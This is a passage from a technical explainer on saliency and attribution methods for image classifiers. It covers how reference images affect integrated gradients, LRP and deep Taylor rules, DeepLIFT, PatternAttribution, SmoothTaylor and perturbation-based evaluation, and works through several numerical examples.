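With 0 as the reference and $x = 2$ as the input, the example function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has slope 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and slope 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. The input differs from the reference by 2, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the drop in the output when the pixel goes to zero.

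If the reference is 1.5 instead, the line from 1.5 to 2 stays in the flat region, so the average slope is 0 and the score is $0.5 \times 0 = 0$. Completeness holds for both references, since $f(2) - f(0) = 1$ and $f(2) - f(1.5) = 0$. The score of 0 correctly measures how much the output rises between 1.5 and 2, but it is a poor measure of whether the pixel matters at all.

The method also gives credit to both pixels in the redundant pair from the previous section, $f(x_1 + x_2)$ with both pixels at 1. On the straight line from the black image, the sum reaches 1 halfway, where $f$ levels off, so each pixel has an average slope of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Blacking out either pixel alone would leave the logit unchanged.

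### Why a constant colour hides pixels of that colour

Gradient times input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, and integrated gradients does the same for every pixel that matches the reference, because its score is multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls this factor the delta and the other factor the cumulated gradients. Either factor can make a score zero, and the map does not show which one did.

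*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with an image of a killer whale. With a black reference, the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. The article notes that this follows from the purpose of a reference, which is to represent missing features that should not count as important. But real objects can also be black. The article compares this to a medical model that takes a patient's blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but it would receive no importance with an all-zero reference.

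The effect applies to each colour channel separately. A strong yellow has a blue value near zero, so its blue score is near zero with a black reference, even if the classifier uses the low blue value to distinguish yellow from white.

An invented classifier shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Its logit is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of a ball, with black at 0 and white at 1. For a photograph of a black ball on a white background, the logit is 1. The gradient is the same for every image, so the scores for this photograph depend only on the reference and not on the path.

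| Reference | Ball and background in the reference | Logit at the reference | Score of the ball | Score of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Farthest valid image | 1 and 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
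| Gaussian noise, averaged | 0.16 and 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Training images, averaged | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, is centred on the photograph and stays within the valid range. Half of the training images show a black ball on white, and half show a white ball on black.

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference image, so a pixel that matches the reference scores zero. For a photograph of a black ball on a white background, a black reference therefore attributes the whole score to the background, while a white reference attributes it all to the ball. A mid-grey reference gives the result most people would expect for this photograph, but it would give a ball of the same grey a score of zero.

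### What each reference assumes

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the classifier's output is near zero, so that the scores account for the output on the input image and not just for its difference from the output on the reference. They also recommend that the reference contain no signal, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Using that picture as the reference for elephant photographs would leave traces of the microscope in the maps. They consider both a black image and a noise image free of signal, but prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly.

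Their condition that the reference image give a near-zero output suits probabilities, which are the outputs they explained. It is less meaningful for logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also gives no reason to prefer black or white in the table, since both have a logit of 0.

**Black and white.** Using a black or white reference equates missing information with darkness or light. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero image. They argue that people describe an image's content against pixels of zero, just as they measure a car's speed against the stationary road. They concede that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a black image, and they use those as the reference outputs. This is consistent with completeness, which subtracts the output at the reference,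 whatever its value. But their argument depends on what zero represents. In centred data zero is the average colour, so the same reasoning would favour grey.

Constant images are not neutral to a classifier either. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) filled whole images with the replacement values that perturbation tests use. For most of those values, the classifier still confidently predicted some class.

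Using a **blurred photograph** as the reference assumes that the information lies in fine detail. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas get low scores and edges get high ones. If the blur is weak, the classifier may still recognise the object in the reference, and the scores then explain little of the logit. In the table, the scores from the blurred reference account for only half of the logit.

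**Farthest valid image.** This reference sets each colour value to whichever end of the valid range is farther from the original value. Every value then differs from the reference by at least half the range, so no colour is ignored because it matches the reference. But the reference is close to a photographic negative, which shows the object's outline as clearly as the original does, so the scores no longer measure a departure from missing information. In the table they add up to 2, twice the logit, because the negative counts as evidence against the class.

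A uniform noise reference represents a missing pixel as one that could have had any colour, independently of its neighbours. In a single noise image, some pixels match the photograph by chance and receive scores near zero, leaving scattered gaps in the map.

A reference of Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has the same problem, and with it integrated gradients compares the photograph largely with itself. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that this reference approaches uniform noise as the standard deviation grows.

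Using **training images** as references assumes that a missing pixel could have looked as it does in other photographs. Each reference is realistic, but the image halfway between it and the input photograph is an unrealistic double exposure of the two. Features that the input shares with most of the training set also tend to receive little credit.

### Expected gradients

A single noise image or training image makes an arbitrary reference. Expected gradients, which the previous section compared with SmoothGrad, averages over many. If $D$ is the distribution of references, the score is

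$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Gabriel Erion and colleagues, who introduced the method, draw the references from the training images. Completeness now holds on average:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = z_c(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[z_c(x')\right]$$

In practice the method averages over random draws and needs more samples than integrated gradients to come close to this total. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the extra sampling as a possible trade-off for avoiding colour blindness.

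Averaging does not always avoid it, though. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big)$$

This is the integrated gradients score measured from the average of the reference images, so uniform noise, training images and mid-grey have identical scores in the table. A pixel of exactly average colour still scores zero, because the contributions from brighter and darker references cancel.

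A nonlinear classifier can prevent this cancellation. For the example function at $x = 1$, with references 0 and 2 equally likely, the average reference is 1, so integrated gradients from that reference gives 0. Expected gradients gives 0.5, the average of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ and $f(1) - f(2) = 0$. How far expected gradients overcomes colour blindness in practice therefore depends on the classifier as well as the references.

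### Weighting references by fitness

Averaging gives every reference the same weight. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead give each reference a weight that depends on the photograph. They use six references: black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of uniform noise.

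The method computes an integrated gradients map for each reference and takes a weighted average of the maps. To set each weight, it counts how many of the map's top-ranked pixels must be masked to halve the classifier's score. The weight is inversely proportional to that count, so a map that needs 1,000 pixels gets four times the weight of one that needs 4,000.

On seven classifiers, the weights lowered the average area under the deletion curve from 0.058 to 0.043, where lower is better. The comparison method is called expected gradients, but it averages the same six references equally and does not use training images. The result therefore supports unequal weights over equal ones, but it does not show whether the method beats expected gradients as Erion and colleagues use it.

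The deletion result is also partly circular. The fitness count is a deletion test, so the method favours references whose maps do well on the same kind of test later used to evaluate it. Tran and colleagues say only that the value they write into masked pixels is "neutral", and its colour could affect the weights. For linear classifiers, Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients gives an optimal deletion order when removed pixels are set to zero. By the same reasoning, the fitness count on a linear classifier would favour whichever reference matched the neutral value.

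A second measure compares the maps without changing any pixels in the image. It checks how well the top-ranked pixels overlap with human outlines of the object, and the weights raised the average from 0.407 to 0.455. This is independent evidence that the maps concentrate more on objects. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, and Tran and colleagues warn against treating overlap as a direct measure of faithfulness.

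They also tried discarding references whose weight fell below a quarter of the average. The deletion area hardly changed, at 0.042, so the low-weight references contributed little. Weighting the references takes about 5.7 times as long as averaging them equally.

### Defining the reference by the classifier's output

Another approach defines missing information by the classifier's prediction instead of the picture. In 2023 Hanxiao Tan argued for using the maximum-entropy prediction as the reference, because it gives every class the same probability and so favours none. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) build a path towards this prediction in *FRInGe*.

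Their method starts at the photograph and changes it in small steps, each chosen to bring the prediction closer to uniform, and adds up the gradients along the way. These changes could easily become the kind of imperceptible alteration that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about, so the method penalises speckled changes and speckled images. Removing these penalties worsened most of its test scores. The path may also stop before the prediction is uniform. Completeness then holds relative to the image reached, which depends on the step sizes and penalties. The user chooses these settings instead of a reference colour.

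Martino and Tschiatschek test the maps by replacing pixels with blurred ones. On ResNet-18, the results were as follows:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.178 | 0.415 |
| FRInGe | 0.130 | 0.492 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.096 | 0.563 |

FRInGe improves on ordinary integrated gradients, but Blur Integrated Gradients does better still, even though Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe for a combination of scores that includes these two areas. They suggest that Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path of progressively less blurred copies of the image, may benefit from a test that also blurs. FRInGe's best results come from a version of the insertion test that also takes the size of the scores into account. On that test it beat all ten established methods on five of six classifiers, though its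 lead over Blur Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18 was within the margin of error.

Picard and colleagues also use the classifier's internal activations. They generate an image that produces zero activity in the penultimate layer, just before the logits. The image depends on the classifier but not on the photograph. They propose it as a replacement value for tests, not as a reference for integrated gradients. It would have a clear meaning as a reference, because its logits are the biases of the last layer. The prediction would be uniform only if those biases were equal.

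### Changing the path

Some methods keep the same reference image but change the path from it to the input. Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues published one such method, Guided Integrated Gradients, in 2021. At each step, it first changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives, to avoid regions where gradients are noisy. Completeness still holds, since the same derivation works for any smooth path between the two images.

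A different path can reduce the influence of the reference without removing it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method's score on one evaluation measure varied by 0.03 between zero, mean-coloured and blurred references, compared with 0.15 for ordinary integrated gradients. In the linear example above, a pixel's score is the same along every path, so changing the path cannot reduce the reference's influence.

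### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients from axioms because they distrusted the available tests. When a score falls after an experimenter alters an image, the cause may be that information was lost, that the altered image is unusual, or that the network is faulty. They avoided this problem by using axioms to specify in advance how a method must behave.

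Besides sensitivity and completeness, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires three properties. Two networks that compute the same function must receive the same map. An input that the function ignores must score zero. If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps. The paper cites a theorem by Eric Friedman according to which only path methods have these three properties and completeness. It then adds symmetry to select the straight-line path. Symmetry requires that two inputs score the same if they play the same role and have equal values in both the photograph and the reference.

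Sundararajan and colleagues noted that integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies the axioms, because averages over several paths also satisfy them. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all along the line. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised from zero gives each 0.5. They called the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single out the method within a defined class.

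This makes a good case for the straight line, but every axiom assumes that the reference has already been chosen. The black and white references in the table produce opposite maps, and both maps satisfy all the axioms. The symmetry axiom applies only to pixels with equal reference values. Any two pixels have equal values in a constant-colour reference, but they usually differ in a single noise image. The axiom is therefore most useful with constant-colour references, which give zero attribution to pixels of that colour.

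*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) observes that an explicit reference can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the map answers. This is convincing where the subject has a natural comparison. In particle physics, for example, Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero reference. A photograph of a killer whale has no natural comparison. A black reference compares it with darkness, which few users have in mind when they ask why the classifier recognised a whale. If they instead choose the reference by its deletion score, the choice depends on the values that the test puts in the removed pixels, and the axioms don't specify these values.

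## Propagation methods and their root points

Integrated gradients averages many gradients and needs a reference image, while propagation methods need only a single backward pass. They divide the logit among the neurons of the layer below, then divide each neuron's share among its inputs, until the score reaches the pixels. Most of them don't require the user to choose a reference image, but Sarpong and Commey's argument that additive scores always have a reference applies to them too. Each rule for dividing a score compares a neuron's inputs with another set of inputs, called the root point.

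### How LRP divides a score

LRP calls a neuron's share of the output its relevance. The logit under explanation starts with a relevance equal to its own value, and all other logits start with zero. Let $a_i$ be the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance of neuron $j$. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

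Neuron $j$ distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

For example, suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 2 and 1, weights 3, 1 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 3, 2 and −2 to a sum of 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the neuron's relevance is also 3, the basic rule assigns the inputs relevances of 3, 2 and −2. If the neuron's relevance is 6, these double to 6, 4 and −4.

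The shares always add up to the neuron's relevance, so in a network without biases the pixel scores add up to the logit. A bias acts like an extra input, and its share of the relevance never reaches the pixels.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic rule reproduces gradient times input in a ReLU network. Write $g_j$ for the derivative of the logit with respect to $a_j$, and suppose that every neuron in some layer has relevance $R_j = a_j g_j$. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the logit and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. For an active ReLU neuron without a bias, the denominator in the basic rule is the neuron's own output $a_j$, which cancels:

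$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,g_j = a_i g_i$$

The last step uses the chain rule. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to either calculation, because their output and slope are zero. Repeating the step layer by layer down to the pixels gives $x_i\,\partial z_c/\partial x_i$. The equality also holds with biases if the denominator includes them, because the denominator then still equals $a_j$.

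Basic LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation as gradient times input. The example function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is a network with one hidden neuron, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, and an output that subtracts $h$ from a bias of 1. At $x = 2$, $h = 0$, so LRP assigns all of the relevance, 1, to the bias and 0 to the pixel.

The two methods differ with other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues show that the basic rule is equivalent to a backward pass that uses the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input, $f(z)/z$, instead of its slope. For ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same. The sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments on networks with such functions, the scores were concentrated on a few features and the maps were meaningless.

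### The epsilon, gamma and positive-weights rules

The basic rule is unstable when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by a number close to zero. The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator's absolute value. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the neuron above divides by 4 instead of 3 and passes on 2.25, 1.5 and −1.5. These add up to 2.25, and the remaining 0.75 is lost. Neurons with small sums lose the largest fraction of their relevance.

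The **gamma rule** multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before it computes the shares. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions become 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8, and the scores are 2.25, 1.5 and −0.75. The scores still add up to 3, but the negative score is closer to zero than under the basic rule, which is the case $\gamma = 0$.

As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the gamma rule becomes the **positive-weights rule** (also called the $z^+$ rule or LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$), which ignores negative weights. The first two inputs then split the relevance 3 to 2, scoring 1.8 and 1.2, and the third scores 0.

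Favouring positive weights makes the map depend on how a network computes its function. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, both equal to 1. The positive-weights rule gives each input half of the relevance. If the first input instead reaches the neuron by two routes, with weights 3 and −2, the function is the same, but the first input now gets three quarters. This breaks the requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues that networks computing the same function receive the same map. The basic rule meets this requirement here, because the contributions of 3 and −2 add up to 1, so the first input still gets half.

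### Deep Taylor decomposition

The first LRP rules were heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive rules of this kind from a first-order expansion. Suppose that a function $f$ is zero at some root point $\tilde{x}$. Then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x})}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

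and each term of the sum can serve as the score of one input. For an image classifier, they picture a root point that matches the photograph except that blur hides the object. This is a reference image in all but name.

Such an image is hard to find for a whole network. The search may fail, and it may also end at an imperceptible alteration of the photograph that happens to bring the output to zero. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately. An active neuron is linear in its inputs, so when its relevance equals its output, input $i$ scores $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$. The root point can be any set of inputs at which the neuron just switches off. For the neuron with weights 3, 1 and −2, these points form a plane, and each choice of point on the plane gives a different set of scores:

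| Rule | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0, 0) | 3, 2, −2 |
| Gamma, with $\gamma = 1$ | (0.25, 0.5, 0.63) | 2.25, 1.5, −0.75 |
| Positive weights | (0.4, 0.8, 1) | 1.8, 1.2, 0 |
| Squared weights | (0.36, 1.79, 1.43) | 1.93, 0.21, 0.86 |
| Pixel range, from 0 to 2 | (0.57, 1.14, 1.43) | 1.29, 0.86, 0.86 |

The positive-weights rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights, until the neuron's output reaches zero. It suits hidden layers after a ReLU, where no value is negative, because its root point has no negative values either. The squared-weights rule uses the nearest point on the plane as its root point, which makes the scores proportional to the squares of the weights. The pixel-range rule moves each input towards the end of the valid range that lowers the neuron's output, so here it darkens the first two inputs and brightens the third.

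The third input's score ranges from −2 to 0.86, depending on the root point. A root point of zero measures the effect of the input's present brightness, which inhibits the neuron. The pixel-range rule compares the input with a brighter pixel, and relative to that pixel its darkness helps the neuron activate. This is the same problem as with the black and white references, but it occurs at every neuron in the network.

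Montavon and colleagues require scores to be non-negative and add up to the output, but concede that more than one method meets these conditions. They recommend matching the rule to the values a layer can take, using the pixel-range rule for images and the positive-weights rule for higher layers. Later practice mixes rules, and a combination of the pixel-range, gamma and epsilon rules did better than raw gradients and SmoothGrad in the perturbation tests of *Playing the network backward* (2026).

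### The objection that any map fits the theory

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify the propagation rules. For a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. The rules use closed-form root points, and the formulas do not guarantee that these points lie in the input's region.

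They checked this on a small three-layer network with ten inputs and random weights. For each rule they tested, some root points had a different gradient from the input, so they lie in another region. Some gave exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points explains none of the output. They consider an untrained network enough for a counterexample. The test does not show how often root points fail in these ways in a trained classifier, though deeper networks have more and smaller regions.

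Their second argument doesn't depend on where the roots lie. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. With a root of zero, this is gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives enter the formula for the layer below. The theory doesn't limit those derivatives, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any map.

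This is a good argument against citing the theory as a guarantee, but whether a particular rule, fixed in advance, gives useful maps is still an empirical question. Some evidence counts against the positive-weights rule. In 2020 Sixt, Landgraf and a colleague found that its maps barely change when one randomises the last layer or computes them for another class.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and that each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation of class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and one of class B with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after three they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). The explanations become nearly identical because positive shares average out their differences. The basic rule also has negative shares, which can keep the two explanations different.

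Leila Arras and colleagues defended the rule in 2022. They tested it on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the correct region is known, and the rule's maps picked out the right objects well. They suggested that the averaging might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question clearly changed the maps, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question gave almost the same map as explaining the right one. They attribute this to the network combining the question with the image features before its final layers, so that the question affects the map by a route that the answer does not share.

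Both findings can be true, because a map may fall on the right object without showing why the network preferred one answer to another. Mixed rules reduce the problem, since they use the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers, which makes the maps depend on the class again. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the positive-weights rule in the convolutional layers still produces a fixed pattern, which the layers above can only brighten or dim region by region.

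### A root point estimated from data

Because the root point can be chosen freely, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) learn it from the training images in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They start with a linear model that has two inputs. The first is a signal plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. The model recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, using weights 1 and −1.

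If the signal is 0.5 and the disturbance 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2 and the output is 0.5. A root point of zero gives scores of 2.5 and −2, most of which is disturbance that cancels in the sum. PatternAttribution instead places the root point at the disturbance, (2, 2), which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.

To find that point, the method measures how each input varies with the neuron's output $y$ over many images:

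$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x, y]}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - a\,w^\top x$$

The vector $a$ is the direction in which the inputs change as the signal changes. Here it is (1, 0), because the second input does not vary with the signal. Neurons with a ReLU need a version of $a$ based on the cases in which they are active. Estimating the vectors for VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, a map needs only a backward pass in which $w_i a_i$ replaces each weight $w_i$.

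Kindermans and colleagues call these scores correct for the linear model and LRP's scores incorrect, which holds if a map should show where the signal is. But PatternAttribution gives the second input a score of 0, even though the model depends heavily on it and setting it to zero would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish a pixel's importance to a model from the information it carries. By that standard, the zero root arguably describes the model better.

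One test on ImageNet photographs replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their mean colour, starting with the highest-scored patch. The class probability fell fastest, by a wide margin, with PatternAttribution's scores. A simpler estimate that ignored the ReLU did worse than the zero root, so using data alone does not explain the gain.

### DeepLIFT's reference activations

LRP's zero root need not correspond to any image, because a network does not usually produce zeros in every hidden layer at once. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) instead runs the network on a reference image and records the output of every neuron. It then explains how far each neuron's output on the photograph differs from this reference activation.

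The backward pass multiplies factors along each route from the logit to a pixel and adds up the products, as the chain rule does. The factor for a linear step is its weight. Under the Rescale rule, the factor for a nonlinearity is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, whereas an ordinary gradient uses the slope. Finally, the method multiplies each pixel's total by its value in the photograph minus its value in the reference.

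For the example function at $x = 2$ with a reference of 0, the values are as follows:

| Quantity | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $1 - x$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's output changes by −1 while its input changes by −2, so its factor is 0.5, although its slope at the input is 0. The two linear steps each have a factor of −1. The product of the three factors is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass to give the pixel the same score as integrated gradients, while basic LRP gives it 0.

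Comparing activations with their reference values also removes sudden jumps in the attribution scores. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −10 outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10. Just above that point the output is tiny, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly above 10 for the input and assigns −10 to the bias. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives the input a score equal to the neuron's output.

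DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, at least in networks made of linear steps and functions of a single input. Ancona and colleagues describe it as an approximation to integrated gradients that averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately, while integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network. They found it a good approximation in most of their experiments, especially on simple networks.

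When a network multiplies signals, the propagated scores may not sum to the change in output. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a zero reference, the output rises from 0 to 1. If the backward pass treats the multiplication with ordinary derivatives, each input scores 1 and the total is 2. The first version of DeepLIFT, from 2016, had a special rule for products, which gives each input 0.5 here. Any implementation for networks that multiply signals needs a similar rule.

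For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading and added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. It is meant to approximate Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change from their reference values to their actual ones.

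The user must still choose a reference. For a linear classifier, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients, so black and white references still produce opposite maps. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to average over several references. *MambaLIFT* (2026) combines DeepLIFT's reference activations with a gamma-type rule for the convolutions in VMamba, an image network.

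### Two networks with identical outputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested what happens to a map when only the numbers that encode the image change. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and built a second network for the shifted images. It kept all the weights of the first and differed only in the biases of its first layer:

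$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

Here $m$ is the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The new bias cancels the shift, so both networks have the same hidden activations, outputs and gradients for every digit, and the same accuracy of 98.3%. One would expect their maps to be the same too.

| Method | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
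| Integrated gradients, zero reference | No |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero root (LRP) | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution root | Yes |

Gradients pass because they don't involve the pixel values directly. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which differ between the two networks. It can't score the black background in the first network or the white strokes of the digit in the second.

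The two references for integrated gradients behave differently because Kindermans and colleagues define black as the lowest value in the dataset. That value moves from 0 to −1 with the data, so the difference between photograph and reference stays the same. A zero reference stays fixed, so the first network's map compares the photograph with black and the second network's map compares it with white. PatternAttribution passes because it relies on covariances, which stay the same when a constant is added to every input.

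The black reference also fails under a more complex shift. Kindermans and colleagues added the same checkerboard to every image and again corrected the biases. A reference set to the dataset's lowest value is uniform, so it no longer matches the background, and the checkerboard appears in the maps. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected. They also used a hand-drawn cat to build a shift that would give one chosen digit a misleading gradient-times-input map.

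The experiment is a convincing objection to specifying a reference by its numerical values without regard to what they depict, but a weaker objection to integrated gradients itself. If the user also adds the checkerboard to the reference, every difference and every gradient stays the same, and so does the map. The reference has to keep representing the same picture, even if its numerical values change.

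The same reasoning suggests a fix for LRP. Both networks have identical hidden layers, so their maps can differ only because of the first-layer rule. The pixel-range rule measures each input from the ends of its valid range, which shift with the data. It would therefore give both networks the same map if all the layers above used the same rules, but Kindermans and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

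### SmoothTaylor

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, return to expanding the whole network and replace the single root point with many. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the photograph to get a root point $x + \varepsilon$, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the photograph and the root, and averages over 100 to 200 such points:

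$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial z_c(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The roots should be near enough to the image for the expansion to hold and far enough apart for the noise in the gradients to average out. SmoothTaylor is the same as expected gradients with Gaussian references, except that it takes the gradient only at the noisy image, not at points along the path to it. Goh and colleagues present it as a special case of SmoothGrad in which each gradient is multiplied by the noise added to the image. Their theorem omits the minus sign, but this doesn't affect their tests, which rank by absolute values.

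Goh and colleagues choose these points so that the output is almost the same as at the photograph. The points are therefore not roots in the sense of Montavon and colleagues, whose deep Taylor decomposition looks for a point where the output is zero. If the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the photograph and at the chosen point, their sum is close to zero and can't account for the logit.

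For Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows what the average measures:

$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x) = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde{z}_c(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

where $\tilde{z}_c$ is the smoothed logit that SmoothGrad differentiates once. SmoothTaylor thus measures how sharply the smoothed logit bends. For the example function at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 1$, the score is 0.242, although the output at the photograph exceeds the average output at the roots by only 0.083. For a linear classifier every pixel's true score is zero, as it is for expected gradients with these references, and a map from 150 roots would show only sampling error. That error is larger for pixels with larger weights, so the map could still look informative.

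Goh and colleagues report that, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SmoothTaylor's maps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients and located the important regions better. They tested the second property by replacing the highest-scored regions with random colours and recording how far the output fell. Their results for integrated gradients alone bear on the question that Sturmfels and colleagues left open, whether a noise reference does better when the test also replaces regions with noise. Replacing an all-zero reference with a single image of uniform noise lowered the area under the curve, where lower is better, from 23.63 to 21.51 on DenseNet121 and from 22.87 to 21.05 on ResNet152, two convolutional classifiers. One would expect this if matching the reference to the test helps, but noise could also simply be the better reference. Telling these explanations apart would require a second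 run that replaces the regions with a constant colour.

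## How a perturbation test scores an attribution map

Most perturbation tests, including the one that Goh and colleagues used, follow the same procedure:

1. Rank the pixels of a photograph by their scores.
2. Write the replacement value into the first batch of pixels.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its output for the class.
4. Continue with the next batch until a chosen share of the pixels is gone.
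5. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, the output falls early and the area is small. The tester then averages the areas over many photographs. Nearly every step involves a choice that can change the result.

### Pixel flipping

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, used an early version of the test, pixel flipping, to check LRP on MNIST digits. They coded white as −1 and black as 1, so they could flip a pixel's color by multiplying its value by −1. The output for the correct digit fell much faster when they flipped the highest-scored pixels than when they flipped the pixels with scores nearest zero.

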